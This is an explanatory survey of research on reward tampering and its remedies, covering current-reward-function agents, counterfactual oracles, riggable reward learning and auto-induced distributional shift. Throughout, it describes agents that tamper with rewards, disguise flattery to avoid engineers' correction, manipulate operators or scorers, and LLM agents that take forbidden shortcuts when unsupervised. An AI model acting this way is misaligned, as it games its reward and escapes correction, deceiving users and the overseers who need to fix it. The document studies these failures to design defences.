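The reward-tampering paper, which first appeared in 2019, describes three kinds of tampering, not all of which require an agent to rewrite its own code. First, an agent can tamper with the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. Second, an agent can tamper with the feedback that trains the function, for example by avoiding a person who would correct it or by forging an update from its manufacturer. Third, it can feed the function false inputs. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

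Current-reward-function optimization addresses tampering with the reward function and with its feedback. Both kinds of tampering work by changing the function that scores later states, but the agent now plans with today's function instead. The scheme does not address false inputs, because today's function still rewards the car for arriving when it is given the false GPS reading. The 2016 results have the same gap, since the realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function but might alter the chessboard program to report wins.

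To address tampering with the reward function's inputs, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera can still know that it is looking at a picture. This approach requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Designers can combine the approach with current-reward-function optimization.

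### One changed index

Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the parameters of the reward function in force at that step, so that the agent receives $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. An agent planning at step $k$, with the episode ending at step $m$, maximizes the expected value of one of these sums:

$$\text{ordinary RL:}\ \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function:}\ \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

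The only difference is the index on $\Theta$. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. Learn a model that predicts how states follow from actions. If nobody has written the reward function down, learn a model of that as well.
2. Take each candidate plan and run it forward inside the model to get a sequence of imagined states.
3. Score every imagined state with the reward function held now, and add up the scores.
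4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then plan again from the new state with whatever reward function is in force by then.

In the help-or-flatter example, the user's standards correspond to $\Theta$. The day-one standards do not include the 0.5 bonus for a good mood, so flattering and then helping now scores $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$, while helping twice scores 1.2. The assistant therefore helps on both days.

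Myopic optimization gives the same result here, but not when the benefit of a good reply comes later. Suppose the assistant could spend day one teaching the user to describe problems clearly. The user rates the lesson 0.5, and the lesson makes possible a helpful reply on day two that rates 0.9 by the same standards. A myopic learner skips the lesson, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. An agent that plans with the current reward function gives the lesson, for a total of 1.4.

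This depends on where the designer draws the line between the world and the reward function. If the designer treats the user's mood as part of the world, then "happy users add 0.5" becomes part of today's reward function, and flattering first again scores highest, with 1.4. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem can't determine where the line belongs. The designer has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which influences on it are legitimate.

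### Protecting the function or accepting correction

An agent that always plans with its current reward function may undo its own work when the function changes. For example, it might push rocks into a goal area and then, once the function favours diamonds, push the rocks out again to make room. This is time inconsistency (TI). Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering if it predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, and TI-ignoring if it plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions.

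The difference matters most when the reward function is wrong and someone is about to fix it. Suppose the assistant's first reward function mistakenly gives 0.6 for flattery and 0.3 for help, and mood has no effect. Engineers will notice the flattery overnight and swap the two values unless the assistant disguises it, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The table shows the total reward each agent expects over the two days.

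| Agent | Flatter openly | Disguise the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| TI-considering | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| TI-ignoring | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

The TI-considering agent expects to help on day two if the engineers correct it. Today's function gives only 0.3 for helping, so the agent sacrifices 0.1 for a disguise that prevents the correction. The TI-ignoring agent expects to go on flattering whatever happens, so it sees no benefit in a disguise. The engineers correct it, and it helps on day two. Ordinary RL also accepts the correction here, because the new function gives as much reward for help as the old one gave for flattery. So a method for preventing tampering can create a motive to resist correction that was absent under ordinary RL.

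Everitt and colleagues illustrate the split with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square and pushes objects. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, at +1 each, and no rocks, at −1 each, but the reward function starts out favouring rocks. Two tiles store the values for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a tile flips its value. Passing the user sets both values correctly. They derived what an optimal agent of each kind would do, without training any:

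- Under ordinary RL, the agent sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- The TI-considering agent stays away from both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks.
- The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of the layout. It has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out, so if the user were in a far corner, it would go on gathering rocks.

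The proofs use causal influence diagrams. Under ordinary RL, a path runs from the first action to the next reward function and then directly to a reward, so the agent can have a control incentive over the function. Scoring with the current function removes the direct link. For the TI-considering agent, one indirect path remains. The first action affects the later reward function, which affects the second action, which affects a state scored by the current function. The agent can use that path only to keep its later actions in line with its present goals, so it tries to preserve the function. The diagram for the TI-ignoring agent represents the future as the agent imagines it, in which the later function has no effect on its actions. No path leads from that function to a reward, so the agent has no control incentive over it.

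In 2016 the ignorant agent's indifference looked like a defect. The later paper treats much the same indifference as an advantage if people may need to correct the agent, but prefers the TI-considering design if protecting the reward function from accidents matters more. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action it actually takes next, may be TI-considering, while Q-learning, which learns as if it would take the best action next, may be TI-ignoring.

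Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, restates the case against the first kind of agent, which regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Such an agent gains by weakening people's power to override it. A goal of promoting human welfare would stop it from killing the people who hold that power, but not from managing them. Clark concedes that researchers dispute how often real systems have settled goals. Clark also accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal can do better by deferring to people, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are rational.

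The reward-tampering paper also describes a design that takes advantage of this uncertainty. The agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the gridworld it would go to the user as soon as possible. But the designer must specify in advance how corrections relate to the truth, and an agent with a poor specification may dismiss a correction that it should have accepted. (Another design in the paper uses the reward function that the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.)

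### What can go wrong with today's function

Each arrow left out of the diagrams represents an assumption. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, and it must not score its later versions. For a TI-considering agent, it must also carry no information about how the world will develop. A program on a server may nearly meet these conditions, but a human user doesn't. If a cheerful user asks easier questions, the user's mood affects the next state as well as the next rating, so the assistant again has a reason to flatter, even when the day-one reward function judges the outcome.

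The scheme also requires an accurate world model and a reward function that is sound to begin with and can score imagined states. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) observe in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that none of the earlier papers on the idea evaluated it in practice. They adapt it to standard deep reinforcement learning. When the reward for a new experience differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It then scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower.

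They tested the method on four gridworlds, including a version of the rocks-and-diamonds board, and on three simulated robot tasks with false sources of reward. It performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the false sources. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

Their results also show how much the method depends on each assumption. In one gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a world model that kept track of the real tomatoes. A model that treated the bucket's effect as real would have predicted a garden full of watered tomatoes, and the current reward function would have scored that prediction highly.

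They also tried a version without the two-copy comparison, which froze the reward model after early training and used it from then on. This is their closest experiment to plain current-reward-function optimization. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return climbed far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The policy had found states that the frozen model scored wrongly, and nothing in the scheme discourages that.

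The early training data must contain no exploitation of the false rewards. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in versions of the boards with the loophole removed. In the board they studied most closely, 300 steps of early training were enough for every run to avoid the exploit, but with none the method did no better than an ordinary learner. If the reward model has already learned to value the wrong thing, the two-copy comparison preserves the mistake. The researchers proved that if the estimate of true return is never off by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience lowers true return by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with leaving it out. That limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could still add up over a long run.

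### Does language-model training work this way?

Reinforcement learning on language models usually reinforces replies that score well, without planning inside a learned model of the world, but the formula doesn't strictly require planning. A designer could let the system act for real, record the states it reaches, and score the record with a saved copy of the reward function, as the frozen-model experiment did.

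Training against a fixed reward model comes close to this, because the network that scores the replies stays the same throughout the run and no reply can earn credit by changing it. If the scores come instead from live users, or from software tests that the language model can edit, this protection is lost, and the update uses whatever score arrives, as in ordinary RL. A fixed reward model that scores whole conversations will also still reward flattery on day one if it has learned the mood bonus.

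Training on a fixed function also doesn't determine how the finished network will respond to attempts to change its goals. The reward-tampering paper describes two kinds of idealized planner, and a trained network may not resemble either. The paper analyses agents that learn while they act. Its authors expect many of the results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

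For now, the evidence on language models comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a set of safety gridworlds into text and compared the reward that models could observe with a hidden score for what the designers wanted. On a board with a forbidden shortcut, which the observed reward penalizes only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score before any training on the task. Reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, widened the gap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which lets them settle into a rewarding strategy before they discover a safer one.

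Freezing that board's reward function wouldn't help, because it already rewards the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. Opryshko and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting their reward model on a version of the board where the supervisor was always present. When they froze that reward model and dropped the two-copy comparison, the agent still learned to take the shortcut.

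## Rewards taken from a world the output did not reach, 2017 to 2021

A system that plans with its current reward function can't gain by changing the standards it is judged by, but it can still gain by changing the facts. A forecaster scored on accuracy can easily change them because people act on forecasts. If it predicts that a bank will fail and depositors believe it, the bank fails and the forecast scores well. From 2017 on, Stuart Armstrong and others proposed scoring the system on what happens in a world that its output did not affect.

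### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would get its operators to release it, after which it would collect the maximum reward. An oracle that maximizes reward would give that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer removes this motive, but also any reason to give a useful answer.

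Their counterfactual oracle gets around this by scoring only a random few of its answers, which nobody reads:

1. The oracle gives an answer $o$ to a question about a measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. A random draw erases the answer with some small probability. Call this event $E$.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.
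4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the true value of $F$, compares it with the stored answer and pays the reward.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. An erased answer can't affect the outcome, so the best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the forecast.

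Suppose a company will make a profit of either 4 million or 16 million, with equal probability, if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 10 million changes nothing, but publishing a forecast of 0 causes a panic that reduces the profit to exactly 0. A random draw erases one forecast in a hundred before publication.

| Forecast | Average score if published | Average score if erased | Expected reward with erasure |
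|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −36 | −36 | −0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | −136 | −1.36 |

A forecaster scored on its published forecasts does best by forecasting 0, because the forecast causes a panic that ruins the company and makes the forecast correct. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by causing the panic, which happens only in episodes where its reward is 0 whatever it answers. In the episodes where its answer is erased, the forecast can't cause a panic, so 0 is a bad guess.

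*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this design as a twin network, a diagram with one copy for the actual world, in which people read the answer, and another for a world in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to control the actual world.

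Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If a forecast was published, the company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, as intended, but its error on published ones did not, because each company's profit ended up 30% above its forecast. The network was far too simple to plan a manipulation, so the experiment can't show how a capable system would behave.

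The companion design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers its designers consider safe, which may be as short as yes and no. Its answers can still be self-fulfilling, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They also warn against splitting a long answer between oracles. Two oracles supplying five bits each could together compose a dangerous message that neither could send alone, unless people check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

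### The reward function the user would have had

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to agents that learn from people what to value. In one example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. The agent gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximize what someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

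Everitt and colleagues analysed this as an alternative to planning with today's function. The designers choose a fixed default policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that should influence the user as little as possible. An agent planning at step $k$ then maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t),$$

where $\tilde\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function that would have been in force at step $t$ if the agent had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The states $S_t$ are the ones its real actions lead to, so it still gets credit for distant results.

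This differs from using today's function when the user learns something in the meantime. In the help-or-flatter example, suppose that on day one the user rates a quick fix 0.6 and a thorough explanation 0.4. That evening a colleague correctly points out that quick fixes have been causing failures, and the user now rates them 0.3 and explanations 0.5. The assistant can give the explanation on day two only if it spends part of day one asking background questions, which lowers that day's rating from 0.6 to 0.5. Flattery still earns 0.3 and adds 0.5 to the next day's rating. The default policy gives plain help on both days.

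| Day one | Day two | Ordinary RL | Today's function | Counterfactual function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | quick fix | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| ask questions | explanation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| flatter | quick fix | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

An agent trained with ordinary RL learns to flatter the user. An agent that plans with today's reward function doesn't flatter, but it prepares for standards that the user is about to abandon. On day two it adopts the new standards and can no longer give the explanation that scores best under them. An agent that uses the counterfactual reward function asks the questions, because that function includes the effect of the colleague's remark, which the user would also have heard under the default policy, and leaves out the mood bonus.

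The result would be worse if the assistant itself had pointed out the failures. Under the default policy it would not have mentioned them, so the counterfactual function would still favour quick fixes even though the user had learned about the failures. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

In Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a suitable default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would favour diamonds if it followed this policy. It therefore gathers diamonds even if it never passes the user, unlike the TI-ignoring agent. The agent still has an incentive to learn more about the counterfactual reward function. Designers will usually welcome this, but Everitt and colleagues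 note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong and colleagues define what it means for an agent to manipulate its own reward learning. They describe the learning process as a rule $\rho$ that assigns a probability to each reward function $R$, given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. The agent starts with prior beliefs $\xi$ about which environment $\mu$ it is in.

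A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$, which gives reward functions probabilities based on the environment alone, satisfies

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

for every reward function and history. The agent's history then matters only as evidence about the environment it is in. A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over possible histories, is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to influence.

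Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career and earns 10, while medicine earns 1. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which kind of process this is:

- If the child knows that the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child picks a career by picking a parent. The process is riggable.
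- If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, so the child can influence the result.

Fixing the odds of each reward function gives little protection against manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change this rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The chance that its reward function favours white stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

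The paper turns the career example into a small gridworld and trains agents on it. Money and a stethoscope are each one step from the start, in different directions. The father is nearer than the mother, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the answer she would give determines its reward function.

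| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (agent knows) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (agent knows) | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because the reward function changes only when the agent hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would remove the half-credit for money. It calculates its own reward as 4.9.

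The table uses the mother's answer to define the true reward, as the counterfactual agent does, so the comparison favours that agent by design. Only the third result depends on this choice, since nothing in the gridworld makes the mother a better judge than the father. In the first case, the detour to the mother lowers the reward by 0.4 under either reward function, and in the second, no parent would have approved of taking the money.

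### Making erasure work

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) explains that erasure amounts to choosing training examples at random. The draw comes after the answer, so an oracle that can't predict the draw can't answer honestly when it will be scored and manipulatively when it won't. A predictable random-number generator would remove this protection. An oracle that could influence the draw would also have a motive to do so. If scores are never above zero, as in the company example, it does better by preventing erasures, and if they are always positive, it does better by causing them.

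The erased answer must also have no other way of affecting the outcome. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states this condition, which in the notation above is $P(F \mid E, o) = P(F \mid E, o')$ for any two answers. Operators would undermine the scheme if they asked a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. But when one firm's forecasts are erased, it can't stop another firm from running a similar oracle and publishing that oracle's forecasts.

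The automated scorer is another weak point. In a comment on Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine that a capable oracle might tamper with. Dai had written that tampering could not happen if the scorer was secure, but later changed his mind. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that gradient descent would not optimize for tampering. Dai then pointed out that an oracle that minimizes its actual error behaves exactly like one that minimizes the scorer's reading, as long as neither has a chance to tamper, so training on behaviour alone can't select for one over the other.

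Training must also not credit an action with reward from later episodes, or a system could gain from giving an answer today that makes tomorrow's questions easier. Christiano said that most training algorithms in use roughly converge to maximizing reward within each episode. Evan Hubinger, also an AI researcher, argued in a separate comment that a trained system might still pursue reward in later episodes if such goals are simpler for training to find.

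A related problem had come up a few weeks earlier, when Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 in *Contest* for good questions to ask either oracle. Hubinger suggested that after an erasure, a human should answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle should be rewarded according to how well it had predicted the human's answer. Dai asked whether the oracle might then shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the human's answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when those smaller answers were erased too, but conceded that it would then rarely get a reward. Dai added that people would have to work through an exponentially growing number of questions by hand.

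Scored episodes are already scarce in the basic design. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, a thousand scored answers take a hundred thousand questions. An erased answer can also be scored only if the correct answer later becomes known. A question about whether a medical treatment works trains the oracle only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, without having read the oracle's answer. Asking many questions at once helps, because one erasure then allows all the answers to be scored. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. No real erasures are needed, but the answers are then only as good as the model.

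### Using an answer about another world

Even a perfect answer describes a world in which nobody read it. In the company experiment, investors who read a forecast of 10 would see a profit of 13. This is an advantage for warnings, since a good flood warning leads people to prevent the damage it predicts. For other questions it can be a serious limitation, and Armstrong admits in *Contest* that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers. To choose which research team to fund, he suggests that the operators commit to funding two random teams for a year if the answer is erased, and ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the other.

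Armstrong also argues that a counterfactual forecast is easier to interpret than a fixed-point prediction, which has to come true after people have read it and could be almost anything. He adds that operators can estimate how much an answer would influence events by comparing the oracle's forecasts with and without assuming that its answer will be erased.

Accuracy can itself be dangerous. Dai describes a case where a hostile AI takes over the scoring system in the future that the oracle is predicting. The highest-scoring answer is then whatever that AI chooses to reward, and people will read that answer in most episodes and may act on it. One contest participant worried that a chain of oracles could relay such messages from decades ahead, and proposed that people stop using oracles for $N$ days after erasing a forecast about the next $N$ days.

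### Computing the counterfactual and choosing the default

The oracle doesn't need a causal model to learn about the world without its answer, because erasures sometimes produce that world. An agent with a counterfactual reward function never sees what the same user would have wanted under the default policy, so it has to infer this. Everitt and colleagues say it can if the user's standards arise from stable causal mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in both worlds. In the example above, the assistant would have to work out how much of the day-two rating came from the colleague's remark and how much from flattery. This may also take a lot of computation.

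The reward function then depends on the default policy. In the career gridworld, a default of walking to the father would have changed the correct career whenever the parents disagreed. Doing nothing isn't a neutral default either, because a user whose assistant never replied might stop using it, and the resulting reward function would contain little information about which replies are good.

Armstrong's post on sequence predictors describes a narrower version, which resembles later path-specific objectives. This version fixes only certain variables, such as whether people read the answer, at the values they would have had under a default action. Everything else responds to the action the agent actually takes. The agent can estimate the score only if every value these variables could take under the default action is also possible under its other actions.

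Armstrong and colleagues accept that designers would have to settle a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the process open to correction. The agent plans as though the current learning process will never change, so it has no reason to prevent people from changing it. If the default turns out to be bad, users can switch to a process that always returns the reward function currently in force.

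## Short-sighted learners that still exploited their influence

A counterfactual oracle can't raise its score by influencing people, because it gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. A discount factor of zero or a stop-gradient gives weaker protection, because the learner's influence still raises the rewards it collects later, even though the update leaves out this effect. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues asked whether that protection is enough in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. The full experiments are in the 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues, which introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift. In several of them, the learners still exploited their influence.

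### Hidden and revealed incentives

Not every change in a system's data is auto-induced. A crash predictor trained in summer will encounter snowy roads in winter, but using the predictor doesn't cause the snow. Auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. In news recommendation, driving readers away is covariate shift, and changing their interests is concept shift.

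Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a classifier would score better if it fitted the test questions, so that incentive is present, but researchers hide it by keeping the test set out of training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) describes hiding an incentive as optimizing with an inaccurate causal model, in which the system's outputs have no effect on some part of the user, and a stop-gradient does this.

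When a learner doesn't manipulate anyone, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or the incentive may be revealed and the learner too small or too briefly trained to act on it. To separate the two cases, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on their code.

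### The two unit tests

In the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both have mean zero and the loss is squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5, in which case $y_1$ is 0.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$. Honest predictions then have an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts 0.51 for $y_2$ adds about 0.26 to its average loss on that target but has no loss on the other, so its total is about 1.26. In either case, the gradient of the present loss pulls the prediction for $y_2$ back towards 0, because the reduction appears only in the next step's loss.

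The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The agent can't observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number, its probability of defecting. If it cooperates with probability $p$, its average reward is $p/2 - 1/2$. The slope of 1/2 is the sum of a direct term of −1/2, from the effect on the current reward, and a shift term of +1, from the effect on the next reward.

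Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test. Like flattery on day one in the assistant example, it is a sacrifice now that makes later conditions more favourable. An agent trained with a discount factor of zero is supposed to defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

Plain gradient learners passed both tests. Ordinary gradient descent kept its predictions near zero, and REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero learned to defect.

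### Copying the better performers

Krueger and colleagues then put an outer loop around the same learners. Population-based training is a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate, which gradient descent doesn't adjust itself. It works like this:

1. Train many learners in parallel for an interval of $T$ steps.
2. Rank them by performance. In the unit tests, this was the reward or loss on the last step of the interval.
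3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their parameters and their settings.
4. Change everyone's settings slightly at random and go back to step 1.

Each learner was still as short-sighted as before, yet many populations now failed both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, failure required a large population and a short interval between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. A short interval allows more rounds of copying and gives the gradient less time to turn that learner into a defector.

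One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the inner one. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, which fits this explanation.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, when it ranks learners after every step by that step's reward alone. The second explanation is that a learner's actions are correlated across steps. A learner that is likely to cooperate now probably cooperated on the last step too, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit. One that cooperates 90% of the time averages a reward of −0.05 per step, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Ranking learners by a single step's reward therefore favours those that cooperate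 more often, even though cooperating lowers the reward on that step.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, until agent 1 switches to defecting. The example has no inner training, and after each step the worst agent becomes a copy of the best.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 becomes a defector |
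| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 copies agent 2, so no change |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 copies a cooperator, so no change |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

The paper describes the first two steps and states that the cycle then repeats. But if one keeps applying the rule, defection dies out, because a defector gains once and then faces the consequences of defecting.

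### Q-learning with no outer loop

The correlation can cause failure without selection between learners. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of zero, the estimate is the action's average immediate reward so far. Krueger and colleagues had the agent choose at random on 10% of steps.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But the previous action depends on the agent's own habits. While the agent favours cooperation, it defects on only about 5% of steps. Those defections earn 0.45 on average, so its estimate of the value of defecting slowly rises. When that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect on 95% of steps, and defecting soon earns about −0.45 on average.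 The agent is now defecting 19 times as often as before, so the estimate falls quickly and the agent goes back to cooperating. The estimate for cooperating changes little while the agent favours defection, because it hardly ever cooperates then.

In 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues show first, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Over all 30 runs, it learned to defect in 20 and mostly cooperated in the other 10, where both estimates were near −0.07. This failure to defect lasted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, though they don't claim to have proved that it is permanent.

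The result also depended on a contrived start. The agent began with one invented memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −1/2, and with its previous action set to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. So the result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning often fails this way.

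Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) provide some theory for such cases in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They study learners that estimate the value of each action in environments whose rewards depend directly on the learner's policy. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize behind. For any fixed policy, their version gives the same average rewards as the prisoner's dilemma would if you added 1 to every reward and then multiplied by 10.

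Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner ends up taking the action it rates highest and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose chosen actions are the best available given that the learner follows it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which corresponds to always defecting. The cooperative Q-learners don't contradict this result, because they never stopped exploring and kept switching between actions instead of converging. Even for learners whose exploration fades, the conditions Bell and colleagues derive for long-run frequencies don't rule out one that cooperates almost always and defects in increasingly rare spells.

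Economists have found a related effect between separate algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners each decide whether to put their money into a shared pool, which grows and is then split equally. When the pool grows fast enough, they cooperate much of the time, in cycles. Neither remembers past play, so they can't be punishing each other for defections. *Adaptive Algorithms and Collusion via Coupling* attributes the cooperation to a coupling between the two algorithms' estimates, and gives a condition under which the coupling is sure to disappear.

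### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that does not change the learning algorithm. It runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to another copy after each step, in a fixed rotation. If $N$ is larger than the interval $T$, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so helping a rival puts the cooperating learner at a disadvantage. The swap also breaks the correlation, because another learner took the previous action in each copy.

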